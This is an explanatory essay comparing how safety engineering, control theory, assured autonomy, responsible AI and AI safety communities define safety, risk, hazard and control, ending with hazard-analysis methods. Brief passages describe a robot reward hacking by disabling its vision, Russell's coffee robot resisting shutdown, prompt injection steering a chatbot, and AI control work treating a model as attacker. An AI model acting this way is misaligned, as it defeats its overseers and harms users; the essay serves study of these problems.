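# Safety engineering, assured autonomy, control theory, responsible AI and AI safety: shared words and different methods

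## Which communities work on the safety of AI, and where did they come from?

Several research communities study how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm, and they developed largely separately. Safety engineering dates from about 1950 and grew out of missile, nuclear and space programmes. Control theory, which is older, provides the mathematics of steering a machine by feedback. Assured autonomy, a branch of safety engineering, gathers evidence that systems which act and learn by themselves are safe enough for a stated use. Value-sensitive design and responsible AI start with the people a technology affects and with values such as fairness and privacy. The youngest community calls itself AI safety. Its members worry most about highly capable systems, which people might lose control of or use to cause a catastrophe. All these communities use the words "safety", "risk" and "control",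 but often with different meanings.

A few terms recur throughout. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm in some circumstances, such as a wet kitchen floor. Harm is the damage itself, such as the broken wrist of a person who slips. Engineers also count damage other than injuries, and *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) includes wrecked property, a failed mission and damage to the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so the same wet floor carries more risk in a care home than in a student flat. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. A navigation app that sends a learner driver over a mountain track to save four minutes has followed its instructions but not done what the driver wanted. General-purpose AI means models usable for many tasks, such as a chatbot that can draft a letter,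 translate a recipe and repair a spreadsheet formula, whereas a spam filter does only one task.

Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at MIT, uses a narrower definition of "hazard" than everyday speech does. Dobbe (2022) quotes her definition in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, where a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident if it meets certain "worst-case environmental conditions". This definition is practical because it focuses on the system, which designers can change, rather than on outside conditions they cannot control.

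### Safety engineering

Aircraft designers once learned mostly from crashes. They built an aircraft, flew it until something went wrong, fixed the fault and flew again. Engineers called this method fly-fix-fly. *The History of System Safety* recounts that it was unsuitable for nuclear weapons and space travel, where a single accident would be too damaging.

Within eighteen months of the US Air Force's 71 Atlas F missiles becoming operational, four blew up in their silos during tests. The air force had usually blamed accidents on pilot error, Leveson writes, but the missiles had no pilots. Investigators traced a large share of the early losses to design, operations and management. Each engineer had been responsible for the reliability of one component, and many problems at the interfaces between components went unnoticed. The next missile, Minuteman, became the first weapon with a formal system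 safety programme in its contract. NASA set up a similar programme after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967. The Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, also goes back to the 1960s; *System Safety Reference Documents*, a list on the system safety society's website, dates version E to May 2012.

System safety is the branch of safety engineering that treats safety as a property of the whole system. An engineer can measure how reliable a valve is, but cannot call it safe without knowing what it connects to. In Leveson's example, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander although every component worked as specified. The loss came from the interaction between the sensors in the landing legs and the software that shut down the descent engines.

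Defence and space agencies paid for the early work in safety engineering, much of which was published as standards and handbooks. Engineers in this field typically produce a hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong, how severe and how likely each mishap would be, and what the designers will change. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) has a chapter on grading mishaps by severity and probability, and another on techniques such as the fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

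These methods did not fit software well. Leveson argues that in most software-related accidents the program does exactly what its designers intended, so making it more reliable hardly helps. From the 1980s, adapting the older techniques to computers became its own research subject. One of its centres is York, in England, where John McDermid has been professor of software engineering since 1987. According to the University of York's *Our team*, he founded a research group on high-integrity systems and originated Goal Structuring Notation, a way of setting out a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

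### Control theory

Control theorists study how to steer a system that changes over time by measuring its state and correcting it, as a thermostat does with room temperature. They typically produce proofs, for example that a controller will keep an aircraft within certain bounds, given a mathematical model of the aircraft and a limit on the strength of the gusts. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits control theory with helping to make aircraft and cars that are guaranteed to have an extremely low chance of failure. The brief adds that nobody can yet give a similar guarantee for modern machine learning.

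The mathematician Norbert Wiener brought the study of feedback to a much wider audience with his book *Cybernetics* (1948), on control and communication in animals and machines. He also saw early how learning machines might escape control. His article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960) began with programs that played checkers. After ten to twenty hours of playing and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it, so people could no longer assume that a machine can do only what someone has put into it.

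Wiener next pointed out that to stop a machine that is going wrong, people need both the power to intervene and feedback showing that something is wrong. He compared a lack of feedback to ataxia, a condition in which a patient has sound muscles but cannot stand because he does not sense the position of his limbs. A fast machine can leave its owners similarly uninformed. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Since intervention may come too late, he argued, people had better make sure in advance that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Both worries, the badly stated aim and the lost chance to intervene, became central to AI safety half a century later.

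### Assured autonomy

Engineers used to be able to list nearly everything that could go wrong with an automatic system. They consulted domain experts, tested the system in conditions close to real use, and narrowed the permitted conditions when a problem persisted. Wang and Englander explain why this became so hard in *IAA Report on AI Safety and Assurance*, a draft from Johns Hopkins University. An aircraft autopilot works over runways and in open air, but a self-driving car has to cope with a busy city, and its software may rely on a learned model too complex for anyone to read.

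Assured autonomy grew out of this difficulty. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran an Assured Autonomy programme, Johns Hopkins opened an Institute for Assured Autonomy, and the University of York set up the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, now the Centre for Assuring Autonomy. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British engineering charity, funds the York centre. Its *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* page lists a grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028 and describes the centre as a £10 million partnership.

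People as well as methods connect this community to older safety engineering. Richard Hawkins, one of York's lead researchers, had been a software safety engineer at BAE Systems and a safety adviser in the nuclear industry, according to his University of York profile. Wang and Englander define assurance as justified confidence that a system will perform as expected, and the community typically produces methods for earning that confidence. York's first published guidance was AMLAS, a procedure for building safety assurance into the development of machine-learning components, according to the *Foundational research pillars* page of its Centre for Assuring Autonomy. Researchers also publish at workshops attached to the large AI conferences. The centre has lately moved towards newer systems. It announced that it had won funding in 2025 to study how frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose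 models of the time, could be used safely in fully autonomous driving.

### Value-sensitive design and responsible AI

Batya Friedman, an American information scientist, and her colleagues developed value-sensitive design in the 1990s. Designers who use the method identify the values of everyone a technology affects and turn those values into requirements. This includes people who never chose the product, such as a neighbour who walks past a doorbell camera. Later, as banks, employers and police forces began using machine learning, computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists founded conferences on fairness, accountability and transparency. Responsible AI and trustworthy AI are the usual names for the principles and company practices that came out of this work.

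The harms that concern this community are seldom physical accidents such as explosions. Dobbe recounts the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The Dutch data protection agency found that a risk classification system had played a part. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes.

A typical result of responsible AI research may be an audit, a measurement of how a model's errors fall on different groups, or a set of rules that the affected people helped to write. According to Stanford University's report on a workshop, Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind ran focus groups with members of marginalised communities in the United States and used them to develop rules for how a model should behave. Universities and AI companies both support such research. Some responsible AI practitioners have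 looked to safety engineering for tools. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) examined whether two established methods of hazard analysis could improve how developers assess the ethical and social risks of machine learning.

### The field of AI safety

Wang and Englander trace this community to online groups concerned with the long-term future and global catastrophe, from which it spread to universities and companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, was among its first writers. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought its argument to a wide readership with *Superintelligence* (2014). In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) still called the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI about as capable as people across most tasks) an emerging field.

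Much of the early writing was philosophical. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, tried to restate the worry as a set of experiments. Four of the six authors worked at Google Brain or OpenAI, which shows who had begun to pay for such research. They wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design, and thought that nobody needed to invoke superintelligence to discuss them. Their example was a robot that cleans an office:

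- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because the direct route is faster.
- **Reward hacking.** Its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but nobody has time to check each item.
- **Safe exploration.** It may experiment with mopping, though not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
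- **Distributional shift.** It learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals and then uses them in an office.

Side effects and reward hacking result from a wrong objective. Oversight becomes a problem when designers know the right objective but cannot practically evaluate it often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even when the objective is correct, because the data or the model is inadequate.

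The discussion of side effects illustrates the method. Suppose the designer subtracts from the robot's reward a penalty d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the present state of the office and its state at the start. The robot will then resist every change, including the ones people make when they move their chairs. To avoid penalising those changes, the designer can instead compare the office with the state it would have reached had the robot stood still. But standing still can itself cause harm, for instance while the robot is carrying a heavy box. A third version starts from a behaviour already known to be safe, even if clumsy, and improves on it. Amodei and colleagues noted that this resembles reachability analysis, a technique from control theory in which a system may pursue performance only as long as a cautious fallback can always bring it to a safe region.

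The paper also discusses neighbouring communities. Researchers on cyber-physical systems (computers that act on the physical world) had formally verified the entire US federal aircraft collision avoidance system, work the paper calls impressive. But neither they nor the "futurist" community had done much with modern machine learning, where such verification is often not feasible.

Dobbe, writing from a system safety perspective, objects that this programme is limited to the AI component's objective, model and data. He argues that even if developers correct the bias in a predictive policing model, officers will still make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they already over-police, and those arrests will become training data. The 2016 paper partly answers this, since it focuses on accidents as one class of problem among several and strongly supports work on fairness, privacy and policy. But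 Dobbe's objection also covers accidents, which he holds depend on how people and institutions use a system.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, used terms still closer to the engineers' own. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small simulated worlds, each with a reward that the learning agent could see and a performance score that it could not. The researchers classed a problem as one of specification if the reward and the score differed, since the agent was then pursuing the wrong goal, and as one of robustness if they matched and the agent still behaved badly. In 2018 DeepMind researchers added a third category, assurance, meaning the monitoring and control of a system in operation. At York the word also covers evidence gathered before use. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), another DeepMind paper, addressed specification.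 It rests on the assumption that a system can learn its users' intentions accurately enough from data, so that nobody has to write them all down.

### Early attempts to bring them together

Francis Rhys Ward thought DeepMind's three parts could help connect the assurance and AI safety communities. He had worked at York's assurance programme and was about to start a doctorate at Imperial College London. On the Future of Life Institute's *Francis Rhys Ward* page, he described himself as a long-termist, someone who gives great moral weight to the far future. His University of York blog post *A tale of two research communities* (11 August 2020) introduced the two groups to each other. In Ward's account, the assurance community sets safety requirements for current and near-term technology and produces evidence that a system meets them, while the AI safety community asks what happens when AI becomes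 smarter than people. He illustrated the AI safety community's central worry with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. Ward hoped that engineers would come to appreciate such problems and that their methods might help solve them.

A month earlier, Aryeh Englander of Johns Hopkins had made the same complaint to AI safety researchers. In *Key Issues In Near-Term AI Safety Research*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for those researchers, Englander (2020) wrote that many of them knew nothing of a much larger and older community doing closely related work. He added that until recently the two communities had not acknowledged each other much. Both posts report the impressions of people who had dealt with the two groups, and neither contains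 measurements.

Efforts to bring the communities together had already begun. Englander credited the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had jointly sponsored workshops at AI conferences. One project tried to map the subject for all the communities. SafeAI's *AI Safety Landscape* (2020) records its first two meetings, in 2019 and on 6 February 2020. The organisers included McDermid from York, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh from Cambridge, Richard Mallah from the Future of Life Institute and Mauricio Castillo-Effen from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. They wanted an interactive knowledge base that would match up the communities' terms.

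The participants had trouble deciding what belonged on the map, including whether to cover AGI. One reason to include it was that some of its problems, such as alignment and explainability, have counterparts in present systems. But AGI was still hypothetical, and some of its dangers would not appear until much more powerful systems existed, so engineers and regulators might have little use for that material in the near term. People from more than a dozen organisations promised to contribute. By October 2021 a standards directory listed the *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021) as active, with the same aim of building a shared knowledge base.

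Wang and Englander's draft was also meant to help bring these communities together. It reports that members of all of them had begun to hold joint conferences and meet regularly. Work on the draft stopped early, leaving a chapter on specification but only a heading for the planned chapter on AI systems and safety engineering. The meetings continued for longer, and one of the workshop series that hosted the mapping project was still running in August 2024, according to IJCAI's *AISafety 2024* announcement.

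The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), one of the AI safety field's most official publications, calls safety engineering particularly relevant to general-purpose AI and suggests that York's AMLAS may be useful there. Writers disagree about how the two fields are related. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), some only want AI developers to apply the lessons of safety engineering, while others regard AI safety as part of safety engineering. The second view would exclude some projects that a broader definition of AI safety includes.

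## Do they mean the same by safety, risk, control and assurance?

Engineers accept some danger in a safe machine. ISO 12100, the international standard for designing machinery, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, according to *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026). By this definition, a bakery's bread slicer can be safe even though its blade could cut off a finger, if a guard and training make that injury unlikely enough. Industries differ on what counts as unlikely enough, and deciding involves a value judgement, as Fearnley and Habli (2025) note in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*.

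The International AI Safety Report of 2025 defines safety differently. Its glossary, quoted by Dobbe (2025) in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Its examples of such outputs are giving users dangerous information, being used for nefarious purposes, and malfunctioning with serious consequences in high-stakes settings. The definition includes no acceptable level of risk and focuses more on what a system produces than on where people use it.

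### Upstream and downstream safety

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call these two ways of working downstream and upstream safety. People working on downstream safety assess a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, this is the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the car should work, such as road layout, speed limits and weather. People working on upstream safety assess a frontier model apart from any one application. They ask, for example, whether the model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

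A language model can need one safety assessment before release and another for a particular use. Its developer may first test whether it gives out bomb recipes. A ferry company may later have to show that a timetable assistant built on the model will not send passengers to a closed pier. The developer's test provides little evidence about that risk, and the developer could not have tested for it without knowing about the ferry service.

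McDermid and colleagues compare the two approaches by their underlying science, how people identify risks and how they control them. Nuclear power illustrates the difference in science. Fearnley and Habli note that its safety protocols developed around a well-defined set of physical processes with clear thresholds for failure. Developers of large language models have no comparable explanation of why a model answers as it does, and the 2025 report lists this among the special difficulties of general-purpose AI.

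Risk identification also starts differently. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety assurance always begins by describing the system and its setting and listing the hazards. Upstream evaluators begin with the model and ask what harmful things it can produce. They consider who might be harmed only after that, often without knowing who the users will be.

An engineer working downstream can control risk by narrowing the conditions of use, adding a spare component or giving a person the final decision. A model developer has fewer choices. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model further on people's judgements of its answers, and filter the model's inputs and outputs. McDermid and colleagues think the two groups could help each other. Engineers know about common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness,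 and that idea might help in judging a model's guardrails. Developers' knowledge of a language model's weaknesses could inform the safety analysis of a ship that uses the model to plan voyages.

### Can a model be safe by itself?

In a response published a week after the International AI Safety Report, Dobbe doubts that upstream work is about safety at all. He argues that the report mostly discusses reliability, which is how consistently a component does what it should. Leveson has long warned engineers against confusing reliability with safety, and Dobbe applies her warning to AI, arguing that neither property guarantees the other.

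High reliability is not enough for safety. Facial recognition has become steadily more accurate, but people who want to persecute a minority do more harm with an accurate system than with a poor one. Safety does not always require high reliability either, because the rest of a system can make up for an unreliable part. Weather models used in aviation make wrong forecasts, but crews receive fresh measurements during the flight and have trained for sudden changes.

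For Dobbe, only a whole system can be safe, and the system includes people. The report's glossary defines a system as one or more AI models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. Dobbe objects that this leaves out the user and the organisation, and so excludes many possible remedies. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant writes misleading discharge letters. Someone who looks only at the software will retrain the model or add a filter, and will miss other remedies, such as changing who signs the letters, training the ward's nurses or no longer using the assistant for this purpose.

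Dobbe makes a similar complaint about the report's category of unintended harm, which covers malfunctions that hurt people who meant no harm. Laypeople can seldom spot such malfunctions. Developers who already know about them can foresee the harm, so he holds that those who develop or deploy the system are responsible for preventing it.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Safety requirements come from the setting in which a system is used, and engineers translate them into requirements for each component. A general-purpose model has no single setting from which to derive them. It also suffers from what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. The strength of steel limits a bridge designer, but nothing physical stops programmers from adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the software should do. For safety-critical uses, Dobbe recommends simpler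 models that engineers can analyse, but he does not conclude that people should abandon general-purpose models everywhere. He welcomes the report's call for system safety approaches but regrets that the executive summary omits it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had reached a similar view a year earlier in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They compared making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They thought the assumption that safety is a property of the model was so common in AI that hardly anyone stated it, although companies relied on it when they paid for attacks on their own models before release. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He agreed with many of their points but thought that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at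 the level of the system or its use. He did not find it helpful to make blanket statements that exclude either.

Help with weapons is a good test of the disagreement. A model that can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent can do so as a homework tutor, as a garden centre's customer-service assistant or on somebody's laptop. Its developer can decide that something has to change without knowing how the model will be used. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run it without the filters a company might have put around it. McDermid and colleagues, who come from the downstream tradition, also recognise harms that cut across contexts and call them particular risks.

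Part of Dobbe's argument still holds in this example. Whether a recipe leads to deaths still depends on whether chemical suppliers check their customers and whether anyone notices the purchases. He also accepts that training and filtering may make a model more reliable, and objects only to calling it safe for that reason, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. A model can be dangerous in nearly every setting, but tests of the model alone cannot show that it is safe in a particular one. For example, a model that refuses all help with nerve agents may still give a parent the wrong dose of a child's medicine.

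### Which harms belong to AI safety?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini ask what makes research count as AI safety. They explain that the question matters because a field's boundaries affect which projects get money, what its researchers read and whom governments invite to give advice.

Under the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI. This definition is broad, but it leaves out much of AI ethics. Whether a company has the right to decide what millions of people may read is a question about legitimate power, and the answer need not depend on harm. Holding someone to account for a wrongful decision is mainly a matter of justice. Using AI to invent a new form of political representation also falls outside the definition, because it aims to do good rather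 than to prevent harm.

Under the Engineering Conception, a project belongs to AI safety only so far as it uses the methods of safety engineering. That would exclude Bostrom's reasoning about why an intelligent agent might seek resources whatever its goals, philosophical work on what alignment means, and proposals to license large training runs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this is arbitrary, since all these projects aim to reduce harm and some are central to the field.

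They also defend the Safety Conception against the view that AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophe from future systems. They reply that most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. Certain properties of a language model's training text lead it to produce both hate speech and instructions for bombs, so separating research on the two would hide their common cause.

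Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical argument compares three imaginary research communities. The first chooses projects and advisers purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. The second applies the same test but considers only catastrophic harms, and the third considers only engineering methods. Both restricted communities will miss some useful work. In response to the worry that the first community would neglect catastrophe, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that work on catastrophic harms would lose its automatic priority but would still come first if it could be expected to prevent the most harm, though they suspect it would not.

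The comparison is a little unfair because it assumes that the unrestricted community ranks projects correctly, and no restriction can improve on a correct ranking. Real funders have to guess, and specialists may guess better about a narrower subject. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini's recommendations do not depend on a perfect ranking. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, which a company could try without settling how to define the field.

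### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli, both at York, argue that the meaning of "safety" has been expanding, but they do not propose their own definition. They see this as a case of concept creep, a process that the psychologist Nick Haslam named in 2016. One of his examples was "bullying", which in the 1970s referred to children who repeatedly and deliberately attacked weaker children. The word later came to include adults in offices and abuse online, which Haslam calls horizontal creep because these are new kinds of case. It also came to include milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act or one that nobody intended, which he calls vertical creep.

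Fearnley and Habli start from the definition used in safety science, which concerns unacceptable risk to health, property and the environment. They find horizontal creep in two directions. Governments and researchers now discuss systemic injustice as a safety matter, such as when hiring software disadvantages a racial group or fabricated news weakens an election. Others have added human extinction and the permanent loss of human control. They find vertical creep in health. Engineers used to count death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma, but chatbot researchers now propose testing for effects on users' mood and emotional wellbeing.

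Fearnley and Habli see benefits in the expansion. People who look for more kinds of harm may notice how the harms interact. Developers may also have to state in a safety case which harms they considered and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. One drawback is that the word may become too broad to guide anyone's work. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Another drawback is safetywashing, in which a company presents a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli do not judge whether the change is good or bad overall.

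Their account depends on their chosen baseline, which they acknowledge is only one of several definitions in safety science. It also compares engineers' use of the word with that of other communities, so some of the apparent change in meaning may come from comparing different groups of speakers. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gives almost the opposite history. Albergotti (2024) reports in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that she holds that academics and corporate trust and safety teams always meant something broad, and that the British government's AI Safety Institute tried in 2023 to narrow it to technical problems of future advanced systems.

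Albergotti, a technology journalist, also interviewed people who prefer the narrow meaning of "safety". Yudkowsky told him that keeping AI from killing everyone and making banks' lending AI fair are different projects and need different names. Yudkowsky suspected that bias researchers were broadening the word to end work on extinction. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, preferred that people name their specific concern, such as deepfakes.

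Albergotti agreed with them because he thought no single agency could deal with every effect of AI. He imagined the American workplace safety regulator also having to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. He also feared that disputes over the diversity of people in AI-generated images would make work on bioweapons partisan. Nelson replied that the broad agenda, which covers fraud against older people and the mental health of the young, had some support in both parties.

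This dispute is only partly about words. Albergotti's worry about capacity is a reason to divide up the work, but people could do that and still call all of it safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could accept this, as long as the division didn't stop anyone from being heard. People would still disagree about how much money and attention extinction deserves, whatever they called the work.

### Safety and security

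The British institute has since been renamed the AI Security Institute, and many people use "security" and "safety" interchangeably. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan*, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes ways for computer scientists to distinguish the meanings. Someone concerned with safety asks whether a system will harm its surroundings, usually without first asking whether there is an attacker.

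In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as withstanding deliberate attacks. They illustrate the difference with a message *m* sent over a noisy line. The sender attaches a checksum, S = CRC(*m*), a short number calculated from the message. The receiver gets *m*′ and calculates CRC(*m*′). If the result differs from S, noise has probably damaged the message. But a checksum does not protect against a forger, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum. To stop the forger, the sender uses a message authentication code, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), which nobody can calculate without the secret key *k*.

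A system can be safe but not secure, or the reverse. A car that drives well may still let a hacker disable its brakes, and a medical program that protects its records perfectly may still make biased diagnoses. Lin and colleagues also describe how a failure of either kind can lead to the other. In a prompt injection, an attacker breaches security by hiding instructions in text that a chatbot reads, and the chatbot may then give a user dangerous advice. Such an attack is easier if the model has the safety flaw of following instructions in its input too readily.

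Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by whether someone intends the harm, which splits "robustness" between the two. They put a model's ability to cope with unusual weather under safety, and its ability to cope with images that someone has altered to fool it under security. AI safety researchers usually count both as part of their field. They also count misuse, such as a terrorist asking a chatbot for help, which Lin and colleagues would mostly assign to security.

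A model that works against its own developers is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues treat misaligned goals as a safety matter, and by attackers they mean hackers, criminals, states and dishonest employees. Researchers on AI control, who try to limit the harm a model could do even if its aims were bad, plan as though the model itself might be the attacker. This matters for the choice of method because, as the checksum example shows, a safeguard that catches random errors may fail against an attacker that knows about it and tries to get round it.

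### Risk, hazard and control

The older fields do not always agree with each other either. In ISO 12100, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a hot oven door. A toddler standing next to the door is in a hazardous situation, and a burn would be the harm. Under Leveson's definition, the hazard would instead be the door being hot and unlocked. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although "threat" comes from security. These writers also confuse risk assessment, which identifies and evaluates a system's risks, with risk management, an organisation's continuous process that includes assessment.

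Official documents in AI safety have come close to the engineers' idea of risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the goal of risk assessment as understanding the severity and likelihood of potential harm. In ordinary use, however, "risk" often just means a kind of harm. The 2025 report groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and discusses cyber offence, bias and the labour market under these headings.

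Engineers prefer to quantify safety where they can. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes how they first turn a value, such as not hurting people, into something observable and then estimate its probability. Functional safety standards set Safety Integrity Levels, which are targets for the probability of a dangerous failure. A railway crossing barrier, for example, may have to meet such a target. AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, usually produce a plain score instead. If a chatbot refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests, its score doesn't show how often real users will make such requests or what will happen after the two it answers.

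Companies also have their own risk formulas. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to give each hazard a score from 1 to 64. A hard-to-detect hazard scores higher than an equally likely and severe one that is easy to detect. An engineer who reads "risk" as likelihood and severity alone would rate the two the same.

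"Control" has the widest range of meanings. To a control theorist, it is the input that steers a system, and controllability is an exact mathematical property. In the Singapore document, it is a heading for ways of monitoring AI systems and intervening in them. Many AI safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean a future in which people can no longer restrain powerful AI. For users of STPA, a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions, the phrase can describe something as ordinary as a brake command that arrives late. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) tries to connect the two meanings. It treats the safety of any system as the avoidance of loss of control and traces how various characteristics of AI might lead to such a loss.

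"Specification" and "verification" have kept their meanings better across fields. The Singapore document adopts both from what it calls the classic safety engineering framework, in which people state the desired behaviour, design a system to match it and check that the system does. The table below gives the usual meaning of nine words in each tradition, though individual authors use them differently.

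| Word | Safety engineering | Assured autonomy | Control theory | Value-sensitive design and responsible AI | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Likelihood of a harm combined with its severity | The same, under stated conditions of use | Where the model includes chance, the probability of breaking a limit | Possible harm to people, groups or their rights | Often a kind of harm, such as misuse; sometimes likelihood and severity |
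| Hazard | A source of harm, or a system state that can lead to it | The same, including states that a learned component's errors cause | Seldom used; the nearest idea is an unsafe state | Seldom used; "harm" is more common | Used loosely, sometimes for a dangerous ability |
| Control | A measure that reduces risk, or an action that keeps a process within limits | The same, including handover to a person or a fallback | An input that steers a system, usually with feedback | People's say over technology that affects them | People's ability to direct, restrain or stop an AI system |
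| Robustness | Working despite faults and abnormal conditions | Working when conditions differ from the training data | Staying stable despite disturbances and errors in the model | Working dependably for different groups and settings | Behaving well on unfamiliar or hostile inputs |
| Assurance | Justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe | The same, for systems that act and learn by themselves | Usually a proof under stated assumptions | Audits and records that show whether principles are kept | Monitoring and control in operation; increasingly also evidence before release |
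| Specification | Requirements that a design must meet | The same, including requirements for training data | A mathematical statement of the desired behaviour | Requirements based on the values of those affected | The objective given to a system, which may differ from the one intended |
| Verification | Checking that a product meets its requirements | The same, often by testing where proof is not feasible | Proof that behaviour stays within limits | Checking an organisation's claims, often by audit | Testing or proving how a model behaves |
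| Autonomy | Operation without a human operator | The same, as the property that makes assurance difficult | For a set of equations, not depending explicitly on time | A person's freedom to decide for themselves | An AI system's ability to pursue long tasks unsupervised |
| Security | Protection against deliberate attack | The same, including attacks on sensors and training data | Keeping a system stable when an attacker falsifies signals | Protection of personal data, among other things | Protection of models against theft, tampering and sometimes misuse |

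"Risk", "control" and "assurance" probably mislead people most, because they sound familiar to every reader. If a report says "The chatbot's bioweapons risk is low", a safety engineer may assume that somebody has estimated how likely an attack is and how many people it would kill, while an AI safety researcher may understand that the model did badly on tests of dangerous knowledge. If it says "The warehouse reported a loss of control", an STPA analyst might look for a late command to a forklift, while an AI safety researcher might fear that a system was resisting its operators. If it says "We have assurance for the delivery robot", a reader from York would think that a file of arguments and evidence existed before the robot left the depot, while a reader who learned the word from DeepMind's 2018 work might expect someone to be monitoring the robot now and able to stop it.

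## How do safety engineers find hazards, and does it work on general-purpose AI?

Before engineers can say how risky a machine is, they have to work out how it could hurt someone. Four established methods for this are fault tree analysis, failure modes and effects analysis, HAZOP and STPA. A hospital syringe pump that slowly pushes morphine into a patient's vein is simple enough to illustrate all four. Its most obvious hazard is delivering the drug too fast.

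### Fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP

Fault tree analysis works from the top down. The engineer writes the hazard at the top of the page and asks what could directly cause it. The pump's motor might run too fast, or a nurse might type 50 instead of 5. The diagram joins causes with "or" if any one of them is enough to produce the hazard, and with "and" if they have to occur together, such as a runaway motor and a failed alarm. The engineer asks the same question about each cause until she reaches basic faults, such as a stuck valve.

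If she knows how often the basic faults occur, she can calculate back up the tree. If the motor runs away once in 10,000 hours and the alarm fails one time in 100, a patient gets a silent overdose from this cause about once in a million hours. The tree also shows single points of failure. The mistyped dose reaches the top without passing through an "and", so the designers might make the pump reject any rate above a limit.

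Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. Engineers list the parts, write down how each can fail and trace how each failure affects the whole machine. If a resistor in the display circuit breaks, the screen goes blank while the pump keeps running, and the nurse can no longer check the rate. FMEA covers single parts thoroughly, but engineers usually consider one failure at a time, so they can miss dangerous combinations of failures.

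In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team takes a list of guidewords and asks how each could apply to everything that flows through a design. McDermid and colleagues list four: omission, commission, too much and other than. For the pump, "omission" could mean that no morphine arrives, and "commission" that it keeps flowing while the pump is paused. "Other than" could mean that someone has loaded the wrong drug, a hazard that a fault tree about overdoses and a list of broken parts could both miss.

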